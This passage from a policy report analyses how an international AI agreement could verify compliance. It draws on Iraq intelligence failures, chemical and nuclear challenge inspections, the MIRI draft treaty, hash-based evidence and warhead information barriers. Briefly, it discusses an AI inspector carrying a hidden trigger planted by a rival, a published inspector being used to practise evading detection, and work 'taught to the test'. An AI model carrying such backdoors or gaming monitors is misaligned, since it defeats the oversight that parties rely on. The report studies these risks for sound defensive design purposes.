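An inspection ended the dispute over the *Yinhe*'s cargo, but in Iraq the accusers went to war while inspectors were still testing their claims.

Iraq had made chemical and biological weapons before 1991 and had obstructed UN inspectors for years afterwards. In August 2002, US Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" that it had such weapons again. In October, American intelligence agencies expressed "high confidence" that it had chemical and biological weapons, but they agreed less about nuclear weapons. The State Department's analysts were not persuaded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and the Energy Department's experts thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably not for enriching uranium.

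Inspectors returned in November and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites over the next four months. On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that he was presenting "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence". His account of mobile biological weapons laboratories relied mainly on an Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, whom American analysts had never questioned themselves and who later admitted that he had made the story up.

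The inspectors were able to check some of the other claims. Hans Blix, who led the chemical and biological inspections, told the Council that satellite photographs of a supposed clean-up at a munitions depot might show routine activity. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported on 7 March that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic, and that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors did find one real breach, missiles that could fly farther than the UN allowed, and watched Iraq destroy about 70 of them. Blix wanted several more months for inspections, but the invasion began on 20 March.

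American-led search teams found no stockpiles. They concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, the year its nuclear weapons programme ended. In 2005, a commission appointed by President George W. Bush said that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all of [their] pre-war judgments" about these weapons.

One mistake was to treat finding nothing as a sign of skilful hiding. Suppose an official was 90 per cent sure that Iraq had a stockpile, and each visit to a suspected site had a 10 per cent chance of finding evidence of it if it existed. After 20 independent visits that found nothing, the official should have been only about 52 per cent sure. An official who expects inspectors to find nothing whether the accused is guilty or innocent cannot learn anything from the inspections, and the accused has no way to clear itself.

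The damage to trust lasted at least a decade. In August 2013, the British parliament voted against military action after a chemical attack near Damascus, and Prime Minister David Cameron said that Iraq had poisoned the well of public opinion. Within weeks, UN investigators confirmed that the attack had used the nerve agent sarin.

### When the source is a machine

A flag from an AI inspector might be harder to dismiss than any of these claims. State B helped approve the software, so it could not easily say the flag was made up, as it could with a defector's story.

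That neutrality applies only to detection. People still set the threshold, choose which flags to pursue and decide which ones to publish. The inspector in the earlier example raised about a thousand false flags a day, so a government that wanted a confrontation could always find a flag that the inspector had really raised to support one. Haig's laboratory result had a similar appeal because it looked more objective than refugees' stories, but he announced it before a second laboratory had confirmed it.

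A machine could also let leaders accuse without taking responsibility for the judgement. If a leader could shift half the blame for a false accusation onto the software, *C* would fall from 10 to 5 in the example above, and the threshold for accusing would drop from 50 to 33 per cent. An official who ignored a flag that proved correct, however, would have nobody to share the blame with, which also favours accusing.

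Research on whether people trust machines' judgements is mixed. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. National security professionals in one of their experiments were an exception, discounting the algorithm's advice and making less accurate forecasts as a result.

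Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

These experiments suggest that the public might accept an AI inspector's flags at first but distrust them after a well-publicised mistake. They also suggest that voters and security officials could react differently to the same flag, so a leader might come under public pressure to act on a flag that the government's own analysts doubted. However, none of the experiments involved a treaty or a rival state with reasons to lie.

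### Leaked flags

Someone may publish a flag before reviewers have looked at it. While the *Yinhe* was still at sea, a magazine reported that the suspect container was on the ship's cargo list. Tkacik guessed that the leak came from Singapore, whose customs officers had seen the list.

A leaked flag from an AI inspector would be hard to answer. Under the MIRI design, it might contain only the hashes of some suspicious traffic, so outsiders could not judge it. Newspapers could still report that the agreement's own inspector had detected a secret training run. State B could refute this in public only by releasing the records that the design is meant to protect. State A's government would have to endorse the flag or play it down before its reviewers had finished, and playing it down would look weak.

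If only 0.9 per cent of flags are right, as in the earlier example, a flag leaked at random would almost certainly be false. Leakers do not choose at random, but even the most alarming flag of the day may have an innocent cause. The two states could prepare the public by regularly publishing how many flags the inspector raised and how many the reviewers cleared. Readers who knew there had been 30,000 flags last month, nearly all of them false, would be less alarmed by a leaked one.

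### Telling the accused first

State A could instead raise the matter privately with State B and allow time for a joint review before anyone publishes. A mistaken private question does less harm than a mistaken public charge, so State A can ask it on weaker evidence. Tucker suggests a similar scale for public action. A government might voice concern or ask for an inspection when a violation is more likely than not, but it should come close to the standard of proof in a criminal trial before asking other states to impose sanctions. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official whom Tucker interviewed, defended the yellow rain charge, arguing that waiting for certainty would have endangered thousands of people. That argument supports raising a concern early, but not Haig's statement, which presented a single laboratory's results as established fact.

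Private talks have worked in nuclear arms control. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) resolved disputes under START I, a treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, through diplomatic channels and a commission whose meetings were confidential. Under its successor, New START, the United States made its first formal accusation of a Russian violation in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation the next month. Russia had already stopped inspections and gave Western support for Ukraine as its main reason for the suspension, so this sequence does not show that going public ended the cooperation. Private talks may also have succeeded under START I because both governments wanted to keep the treaty.

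The main objection is that secrecy protects violators. The accused gains time to destroy evidence, other countries cannot judge the case, and the accuser can suppress a finding that has become inconvenient. The Soviet biological weapons programme illustrates both sides of the argument. After a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989, the British and American governments confronted Moscow privately, partly to avoid undermining Mikhail Gorbachev. Their experts visited several laboratories in January 1991, which a public accusation might have prevented. But their Soviet hosts had prepared the sites and misled the visitors, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

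Notifying State B is less likely to compromise the evidence if State A already holds hashes of State B's records, because State B cannot then alter or destroy the originals unnoticed. State A could demand the surrounding records in the same message. But hashes don't stop State B from moving chips or copying a finished model, so the review has to be short. Daley warns that inspectors who detect a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied provide information rather than a warning. In Gan's model of a pause, a 30-day review would use up about 8 per cent of the time a breakout takes at the start of the pause, but about 18 per cent two years later. State B could also suspend the disputed work during the review without admitting anything.

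To prevent State A from burying a finding, the agreement could set a publication deadline that neither side can extend alone. State A could also give an outside body a hash of its finding on the day it notifies State B, which would later prove what State A knew and when. These measures would fail if both governments preferred silence, for example because each had found a violation by the other. An agreement with more than two members could guard against this by also sending every notification to its technical staff.

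## Challenge inspections

State B's private answer about the three files may not satisfy State A, which might then want inspectors to visit the site. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit, outside any routine schedule, to a place where someone suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997, has a detailed procedure for these visits, and designers of AI agreements have borrowed from it.

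### From request to report

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory. Members should first try to settle a doubt by asking the other state, which has ten days to reply, but they can request an inspection without waiting for the answer. The requesting state sends its request to the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, and to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose staff carry out inspections. The request must identify the site, the rule at issue and the information behind the suspicion.

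The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Stopping it requires the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 of the 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead. When the council later reviews the inspectors' report, it also considers whether the request was an abuse and, if so, whether the accuser should help pay for the inspection.

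The deadlines are in an annex, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. If they arrive exactly 12 hours after the notice, these are the latest times for the remaining steps, in hours after the notice:

| Step | Most declared sites | Undeclared sites |
|---|---|---|
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave | 24 | 24 |
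| Inspectors reach the perimeter | 36 | 48 |
| Inspectors go in | 39 | 120 |
| Inspection ends, unless the host extends it | 123 | 204 |

The host of an undeclared site can use up most of the five days before entry by arguing about the perimeter. It may propose a wider one than the accuser asked for, and the talks can last 72 hours. Meanwhile, the inspectors can photograph the exits, take air and soil samples just outside the perimeter, and check vehicles that leave, but they may not search people or private cars. That gap matters little if the evidence is a chemical reactor, but it would let someone carry out a computer disk in a coat pocket.

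Inside the site, the inspectors work under managed access, rules that let them check compliance while the host protects unrelated secrets. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical tests to whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask the inspectors to enter only some of the buildings, which they choose at random. But it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation.

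No citizen of the accusing state or the host state can serve on the team. The accuser may propose an observer, and if the host refuses, the report must record the refusal. The host sees a draft within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the OPCW not to circulate confidential details. The final report, due within 30 days, covers what the inspectors found and how much access they got.

### Why no state has asked for one

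OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025. There are several competing explanations for this.

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari blame great powers that protect the suspected violator. The voting rule alone cannot explain this, because a protector would need 30 other members to vote with it within 12 hours. But it could still punish the accuser or shield the accused from the consequences of refusing entry.

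According to the OPCW, members have instead asked for other kinds of mission that better suit today's threats, in countries including Syria, Iraq, Germany and the United Kingdom. Some of these missions helped governments that wanted them, as when Britain called in the OPCW after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury. Such missions are a poor substitute for a challenge inspection when the suspected site is a factory and its government wants to keep inspectors out. In March 2026, after reports of chemical attacks in Sudan, the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* urged Sudan to publish the findings of its own investigation.

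The OPCW also prefers cooperation to confrontation. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how it treated many administrative failings as implementation problems and avoided calling them non-compliance, to avoid political animosity. A formal challenge would look especially hostile to members used to that approach.

An accuser also risks finding nothing. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that a site is illegal, but the host has time to remove evidence, so inspectors would find proof at an illegal site only 40 per cent of the time. The inspection would then have a 68 per cent chance of finding no proof. The accuser would have revealed some of its intelligence in the request, and the accused could present the result as an acquittal, as China did after the search of the *Yinhe*.

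Some governments have preferred force to inspection. In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed sites in Syria a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) questions the choice of one target and argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

The right to request an inspection might still deter violations even if nobody uses it, because a government planning a secret factory cannot be sure that no rival will ask for one. It did not deter Syria, whose air force carried out chemical attacks after the country joined the treaty. Disuse has also left many members unprepared for an inspection. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had still not told the OPCW where a team should enter the country, and 107 had supplied no information about radio frequencies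 that inspectors could use. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to establish a precedent for challenge inspections.

These explanations are compatible, and none of them depends on the council blocking inspections. The chemical treaty made it very hard to vote an inspection down, but a government still has to be willing to make the accusation. The OPCW's staff cannot open an investigation on their own initiative, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

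### Votes to start and votes to stop

The nuclear test-ban treaty puts the burden on the accuser to win approval for an on-site inspection. According to the text published by Justice Canada, at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members would have to approve it within 96 hours of the request. The accuser and the accused could take part in the discussion but not vote.

An abstention counts against an inspection under the test-ban rule but in favour of it under the chemical treaty's rule. Suppose that in a council of 51, 20 members favour an inspection, 12 oppose it and 19 abstain because they do not want to offend either side. Under the test-ban rule the inspection fails, ten votes short. Under a three-quarters rule like that of the chemical treaty, opponents would need 39 votes to stop it and have only 12, so it goes ahead. The difference matters most when the accused state is powerful,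 because the test-ban rule lets smaller states protect it by abstaining, without being seen to vote for it.

Inspections for suspected nuclear explosions are far more intrusive than inspections of chemical plants, so a stricter test makes more sense for them. A team could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, stay another 70 with the council's approval, and ask to drill. Once the team is at work, however, the burden shifts to those who want to stop it. The team reports within 25 days of the council approving the inspection, which continues unless at least 26 of the council's 51 members vote to end it. A government that abuses the right to request inspections could lose that right for a time, along with its seat on the council.

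These rules are untested because the treaty is not in force. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation (2025) counted 178 ratifications, but the treaty takes effect only once all 44 named states have ratified it, and the United States and China are among those that have not. When the United States accused China in 2026 of a nuclear test near Lop Nor, it had no right to demand an inspection there.

### North Korea, 1993

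The IAEA can seek a special inspection without an accusation from a state. Its head can request one if the agency considers a country's information inadequate, and its board can call on the country to comply.

In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that looked like stores for the waste. In February 1993, Hans Blix, then head of the agency, asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea said they were military facilities and refused. In March it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars it from making nuclear weapons, and in April the agency's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council. North Korea suspended its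 withdrawal in June and agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production in a deal with the United States, but the special inspection never took place.

The agency had an accuser and good evidence, but it could not make North Korea allow the inspection. Its request still turned a technical discrepancy into a public refusal, which gave other governments grounds to act.

### Article X of the MIRI draft

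*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for MIRI, that would ban large training runs worldwide. The treaty's Executive Council would start with the United States and China and could add other members.

Under Article X, any party with credible information about dangerous AI work can request a challenge inspection, and the council can also propose one after analysis by the treaty's technical staff. The council has to approve the inspection by consensus. The host must then open the site within 24 hours, compared with five days for an undeclared site under the chemical treaty. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave, so they can catch disks carried out in pockets. Both the host and the requesting party have to approve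 the inspectors, so the technical staff keep lists of people whom the parties have accepted in advance. No party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year on its territory unless the council agrees by consensus to change the number.

The consensus rule lets an accused council member block its own inspection. If China suspected an American site, the United States would have to vote for the inspection before it could go ahead. Neither Article III, which governs the council, nor Article XI, on disputes, makes an exception for a member under suspicion. Article III requires consensus for all proactive decisions and gives each member a veto over the technical staff, so delegating the decision to the staff would not help. The draft cites the chemical treaty as its model but reverses its voting rule. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to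 stop it, and the accused state cannot vote.

Borrowing the rule that excludes accuser and accused from the vote would not work, because a council of two would have nobody left to vote. It would be better to let each side make its 20 inspections without a vote. Votes protect the host from frivolous requests, but the quota already limits harassment and spying. New START similarly allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at the other's declared nuclear facilities without anyone's approval.

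An accuser may use up its quota of 20 visits before the year ends, leaving State B free to cheat until January. State B could hasten this by behaving suspiciously at sites where it has nothing to hide. The accuser would therefore have to hold some visits in reserve, which means ignoring some flags that would otherwise deserve a visit.

An accuser whose request was vetoed would still have other sources of information. The draft calls for American and Chinese inspectors at sites that host larger permitted training runs, and both countries would keep using their intelligence agencies. The accuser could also learn something from the veto itself, though perhaps not much. If a guilty member would block an inspection nine times in ten, and an innocent one would do so three times in ten to protect military secrets, a veto would raise an estimated 10 per cent chance of guilt to only 25 per cent.

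The more serious problem is that Article XII lets an accuser with credible evidence of a forbidden project take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, as a last resort. The council reviews such actions but does not have to approve them first, so a member that vetoed an inspection of its data centre could not then veto an attack on it. Scher and colleagues hope that the draft's short deadlines will persuade parties to wait for a ruling, but a veto would block the inspection that might have made an attack unnecessary.

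The rule works much better when the host country is outside the council. The United States and China would not need the host's vote to send inspectors, and both would have reasons to stop a third country from overtaking them.

### Letting an anomaly trigger the visit

In June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues proposed triggering inspections automatically, so that no government would have to accuse another. A worldwide monitoring network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with readings that operators supplied voluntarily. An anomaly in computing activity would trigger an inspection.

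Their proposal came out of a project at Uppsala University that analysed 99 verification mechanisms in more than 30 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In 95 per cent of the mechanisms in two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that institutions such as the OPCW ran 21 per cent of all mechanisms but 9 of the 13 for challenge verification. At the overall rate, they would have run about 3 of the 13. This suggests that negotiators prefer a neutral body for hostile cases. But 13 is a small number, and a mechanism in a treaty may never be used, as the chemical treaty shows.

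An automatic trigger would also remove much of the stigma of being inspected. If inspectors visited several sites every week because a computer had selected them, a visit would not imply that anyone thought the host was cheating. A great power would also find it harder to protect a friendly country, because there would be no accuser to pressure.

False alarms are the main obstacle. Suppose the network tests 100 compliant sites every week, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. It would trigger 260 needless inspections a year (100 × 52 × 0.05), or five a week. If each inspection occupied ten inspectors for a week, including travel, 50 of the OPCW's roughly 100 inspectors would spend all their time on compliant sites.

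Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that senior engineers in frontier AI earn at least $500,000 a year. At that rate, the 50 salaries alone would come to $25 million, more than a quarter of the OPCW's annual budget. Even established inspectorates struggle to raise money. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW lacked a quarter of its €83 million budget in November, largely because the United States had not paid its share, and might have to pause work on destroying banned munitions in Syria.

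The needless visits would also exceed the MIRI draft's quota. If all 100 sites were in one country, the 20 inspections allowed would run out in four weeks. Staying within the quota would require a weekly false alarm rate below 0.4 per cent, and even that would leave no visits for real violations.

Requiring two anomalies in a row before an inspection would cut needless inspections from 260 a year to about 13, assuming a 5 per cent false alarm rate and false alarms that are independent from week to week. The true number would be higher, because whatever caused one false alarm could also cause the next. A cheating site with a 50 per cent chance of a flag each week would still trigger a visit after six weeks on average. Inspectors could reduce needless visits further by first asking for the records behind an anomaly and visiting only if the records did not explain it.

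Both sides could also manipulate an automatic system. State A could use a front company to rent chips at one of State B's sites and run strange workloads on them, hoping to get inspectors into a building it wanted to know more about. State B could stop supplying the voluntary readings, leaving the network with less to test. Governments would also still argue about who gets inspected, but they would do so earlier, when negotiating the thresholds. The Uppsala proposal leaves calibrating the triggers to later work.

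### Inspecting the site with the three files

State B's site is declared, so under the chemical treaty's timetable inspectors could be inside within 39 hours of the notice. Under the MIRI draft, they would be inside within 24 hours of the council's approval. Neither is fast enough to protect digital evidence, because if State B encrypts its disks, it can make everything on them unreadable within seconds by deleting the keys. Managed access would also need to change. Logging off the computers at a chemical plant protects secrets that have little to do with the inspection, but here the computers hold the evidence the inspectors came to see.

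Suppose first that nobody had recorded any hashes before the visit. Inspectors could count the chips, check whether the links between them were fast enough for training, read the electricity bills and interview the engineers. They could then work out the largest training run the site could have carried out. For example, 300 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed for 30 days could perform about 3 × 10²³ operations. The MIRI draft would allow up to 10²³ for further training of an existing model, so the site could have performed about three times the permitted amount, but the inspectors would not know whether it had.

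A chip keeps no record of the calculations it has done. Plutonium and its waste, by contrast, carry physical traces that show when they were separated, which is how the IAEA caught the error in North Korea's declaration. Computer inspectors would depend on whatever files and logs the operator had kept, and the operator could have edited them.

If State B had committed to its files earlier, State A could detect edits because the edited files would not match the hashes it already holds. Inspectors could ask for the three files, the training data and the code that State B says it used. They would start from the earliest file, repeat the declared adjustment and check whether it produced the second file and then the third. Rounding might cause slight differences, but a permitted adjustment would produce files much closer to the recorded ones than an unrelated training run would.

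They could then estimate the size of the run. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) for each token of data. Adjusting a model of 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens would therefore take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.04 per cent of the draft's limit. If the rerun matched and the total was that small, the inspectors would have very strong evidence for State B's explanation of the work between the first file and the last. They would still need to check where the first file came from. If it matched a finished model that State B had already declared, they would have a complete chain from that model to the last file. If not, the first file might be a late save from a much longer run.

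A visit could also fill gaps that the hashes leave. The taps record only what crosses the monitored cables, so saves that never left the sealed unit would not appear in the hashes. Inspectors could search the unit's disks for them, look for an unmonitored cable, and check that nobody had tampered with the taps. If State B had wiped the disks, inspectors could not recover the contents from the hashes, but the hashes would still show that the three files had existed and when they had crossed the cable.

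All this works only if State B has kept the originals, so the agreement would have to specify how long to keep them. Keeping text is affordable. If each of the 17 billion daily requests in Cankaya's reference fleet took up 10 kilobytes, a year of them would fill about 62 petabytes, or some 3,000 large disks. Model files and training data would need more space. The agreement could also require State B to stop all routine deletion at a site as soon as it received a question about that site, well before any inspector arrived.

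An undeclared data centre would have no taps or hashes, but inspectors might not need them. The MIRI draft forbids keeping more than the computing power of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites, so finding more than that would prove a violation. State B could load three eight-chip servers into a van before the inspectors arrived. But to empty a hall of 10,000 chips, it would have to move about 1,250 servers, weighing more than 150 tonnes in total, past anyone watching the gate.

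## Verdicts the accused cannot examine

When human inspectors visit State B's site, its engineers can watch them work and answer their questions. State B has much less to respond to if the case against it is only an AI inspector's output. An agreement could make that output binding, so that a flag became a verdict without any human decision. A commission could also make it binding in practice by endorsing every flag it could not check.

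Four things might prevent State B from examining such a verdict. One is that the evidence is secret. If State A's inspector combined network records with an intercepted message, State A would not show State B the message. The secret may also be State B's own, in which case State B knows what the files contain but cannot show them to anyone else to clear its name.

The model's reasoning is also opaque. A language model computes its answer from billions of numbers, and even its developers can seldom tell what caused a particular answer. State B could have a full copy of the model and still not know why it flagged these three files and passed thirty similar ones.

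State A may also keep the test itself secret. Harack (2026) warns in *AI Verification* that a party that knows the tests in detail can "teach to the test" and produce work that passes while defying the tests' purpose. Some tests are also dangerous to reveal, such as questions that check whether a model can help make biological weapons.

Finally, a rival may have built the inspector. Even if State A gave State B all the evidence and code, State B could suspect a hidden trigger that makes the inspector raise a flag on command.

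Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If State A published its inspector, State B could look for hidden triggers, but it could also use the published copy to practice evading detection.

| Why State B cannot examine the verdict | Remedy aimed at that problem |
|---|---|
| Secret evidence | A few cleared people see it |
| Opaque reasoning | Trials on cases with known answers |
| Secret test | State A commits to the test beforehand and reveals it to a reviewer afterwards |
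| Built by a rival | Joint construction, or a second inspector built by State B |

A secret test has the simplest remedy. Before the inspection, State A gives a neutral reviewer a hash of its test, including the threshold. If the test flags a violation, State A shows the reviewer the test, and a matching hash proves that State A did not rewrite it to catch State B. Once State B has seen a test, State A can no longer rely on it, so State A would need a stock of tests.

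The two sides can also run a program on their combined data without revealing that data to each other. Harack describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties inspected the code together and kept their data private. The demonstration relied on the security features of commercial chips, and Harack doubts those features would withstand a great power. For state secrets, Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

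### Information barriers

Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s. If a treaty limited the total number of warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that a sealed container held a real warhead before its owner dismantled it, without learning the warhead's design. The laboratories' main answer is an information barrier, a system that takes detailed measurements of the object but shows the inspector only a green or red light.

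Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* describes two ways of deciding which light to show. The attribute approach compares a few properties with agreed limits. The Russian-built AVNG system, for example, checked for the presence of plutonium, a plutonium mass above 2 kilograms, and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1. The template approach compares the object's radiation with that of a reference warhead, which inspectors might choose at random from deployed missiles.

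The host fears that the measuring device will leak the weapon's design through a hidden channel, while the inspectors fear that a trapdoor will make the device pass a fake. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes a procedure to satisfy both sides. The two sides design the device together, neither may include a part that the other does not understand, and either can veto the device's design. The host then checks several identical copies for leaks. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take at least one other home to disassemble.

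Suppose there are ten copies of a measuring device and the host has doctored five. If the inspectors take one home to dismantle, there is a 28 per cent chance that they measure with a doctored copy and dismantle a clean one. If they take four home, the host's best chance of going undetected falls to 11 per cent, achieved by doctoring two copies. These figures assume that dismantling a doctored copy always exposes the change and that nobody alters the device chosen for measurement afterwards. The second assumption is hard to guarantee in a building the host controls. In *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues therefore call random selection a useful tool rather than a complete solution. They also doubt that a red or green light alone would convince an inspector.

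The first assumption fails for modern electronics. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) explain that digital chips may contain millions of components too small for X-ray imaging to check, so they built a barrier from about 500 ordinary analogue parts. It counts the neutrons that pass through an object within agreed time windows, and only 15 of the parts carry the detailed signal. In tests, it distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. Someone could still swap a part during manufacture or shipping, and the researchers leave the certification procedure to later work.

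An AI inspector with 100 billion parameters has 200 million parameters for every part in this device, too many for engineers to check one by one. Cankaya concludes from the nuclear laboratories' experience that rival states should stop trying to build complex chips that both can trust. In the MIRI design, both sides need to inspect only simple components, such as the glass splitters that copy light from one fibre into two.

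### After a red light

A faulty barrier can harm the host as much as the inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports on an exercise in which the host team demanded an equal part in checking the equipment, partly because mistakes could lead to "wrongful non-verification". The inspecting team had not expected to justify its checks to the host.

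Measuring again, the obvious response to a red light, can reveal the number that the barrier exists to hide. Suppose the limit on the plutonium ratio is 0.1, a genuine component has a ratio of 0.098, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.005. The light will be red about a third of the time. If it is red in 7 measurements out of 20, the inspectors can work out that the true ratio is about 0.098. The parties therefore need to agree beforehand how many repeats to allow.

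The parties can learn more by testing the device. AVNG had an open mode as well as a secure one, and its developers demonstrated both on plutonium reference samples in 2009. If a device gives the wrong answer for a known sample, the parties can disregard its red light. If it gives the right answer, they can replace the device with a spare from sealed storage and measure the disputed object again. But MacArthur, Hauck and Thron cannot think of a way to put a known sample into the device without the host knowing which one it is. A host that knew could make a doctored device give the right answer during the test.

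If the light stays red, the inspectors still do not know whether the object is a fake or an unusual warhead. The United Kingdom and Norway ran into this problem after years of building a barrier together. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the partners wrote the barrier's software in two programming languages to see which was easier to check, tried it on plutonium in Scotland in 2012, and improved the analysis. They could estimate its false positives and false negatives in a laboratory, but they still did not know how to interpret a result for an unknown object in the field.

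If a red light persisted, a treaty could exclude the object from the count of dismantled warheads without declaring that the host had cheated. Similarly, if reviewers could not confirm State B's explanation of the three files, an AI agreement could let them count the disputed work towards State B's training limit. State B would lose some of its allowance but would not be declared a violator.

### A neural network as the warhead inspector

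Newer designs try to avoid measuring the secret. They borrow the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the usual illustration, a tunnel splits into two branches, joined at the far end by a locked door. A person who claims to know the door's password goes down one branch unseen. A checker, who never hears the password, then calls out which branch to come back by. Someone without the password succeeds half the time by luck, but would get through 16 rounds only once in 65,536 attempts.

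*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) applied this idea to warheads. The host secretly loads an array of detectors with the negative of the pattern a genuine warhead would produce. A genuine warhead then fills in the pattern and leaves a uniform reading that reveals nothing. Peter Marleau of Sandia National Laboratories told R&D World that the result is hard to trust because the host has to load the detectors and take the measurement itself. He and others have since worked on that weakness. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) reports a measurement that correctly accepted a matching object and rejected one that did not match, and sets out procedures for increasing confidence in the result.

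Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have proposed replacing the reference warhead with a neural network (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm Based on Interactive Zero Knowledge*, 2025). In their design, a neutron source causes fission in the warhead's uranium-235, and the neutrons that come out pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes to an array of 1,024 detectors. The host plugs 60 per cent of the holes in a pattern it chooses, which scrambles the image enough to hide the warhead's shape. The network takes the detector readings and outputs 1 for a real warhead or 0 for a fake. Both sides train it together on simulated examples and then seal it.

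The work so far consists of simulations, and the paper gives no error rate. The simulated fakes included a warhead whose uranium was 49 per cent uranium-235 instead of 96 per cent, and another with 4 of its 12 kilograms of uranium missing. The researchers also intended the network to accept loose pieces of uranium of the right mass and enrichment, as evidence that it had not learned the secret design. A host could therefore keep its warhead and present the loose uranium instead. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reports that the project has completed only its first step.

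A red light from AVNG means at least one of three agreed quantities was on the wrong side of its limit, whereas a 0 from the network does not correspond to any quantity the two sides could discuss. Repeating the test would not help as it does in the tunnel, where a person who knows the password never fails. If the network wrongly rejected a genuine warhead in 5 per cent of rounds, only 44 per cent of genuine warheads would pass 16 rounds in a row. If it had learned to classify a particular design incorrectly, it could reject that design every time.

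### *Veerpalu v FIS*, 2013

Tribunals in other fields have had to decide how far to trust technical tests. In 2011, the Estonian cross-country skier Andrus Veerpalu tested positive for synthetic growth hormone, and the International Ski Federation (FIS) banned him for three years. The body makes several forms of the hormone but the drug contains only one, so the test measures the ratio of that form to the others. The World Anti-Doping Agency had set limits for men of 1.81 and 1.68 for the two test kits in use, intending that no more than one clean athlete in 10,000 would exceed them. Veerpalu's results ranged from 2.00 to 3.07.

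The Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the ban in March 2013. Its panel accepted that the test itself was reliable and thought many factors pointed to doping. But it found that FIS had not shown the limits to be sound. The scientists who set them had used small samples, may have wrongly excluded some data, and had not adequately supported their choice of statistical curve.

The curve mattered because so few clean athletes should exceed the limit. To show directly, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one in 10,000 do, scientists would need about 30,000 samples from clean athletes, with none over the limit. They had far fewer, so they had to fit a curve to ordinary results and extend it to rare ones. Without a sound limit, the panel could not say how unusual Veerpalu's results were.

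After further studies produced revised limits, the same court relied on the test to ban the Finnish skier Juha Lallukka in 2014. Doing the statistics properly had fixed the test, but by then another man who had probably doped had gone free. In an AI dispute, State B could make the same kind of challenge without seeing inside the model, as long as it could see how engineers had set the threshold and what data they had used.

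### The Post Office convictions

British courts did the opposite with Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the person running the branch responsible. It prosecuted about 700 people between 1999 and 2015, mostly for theft or false accounting.

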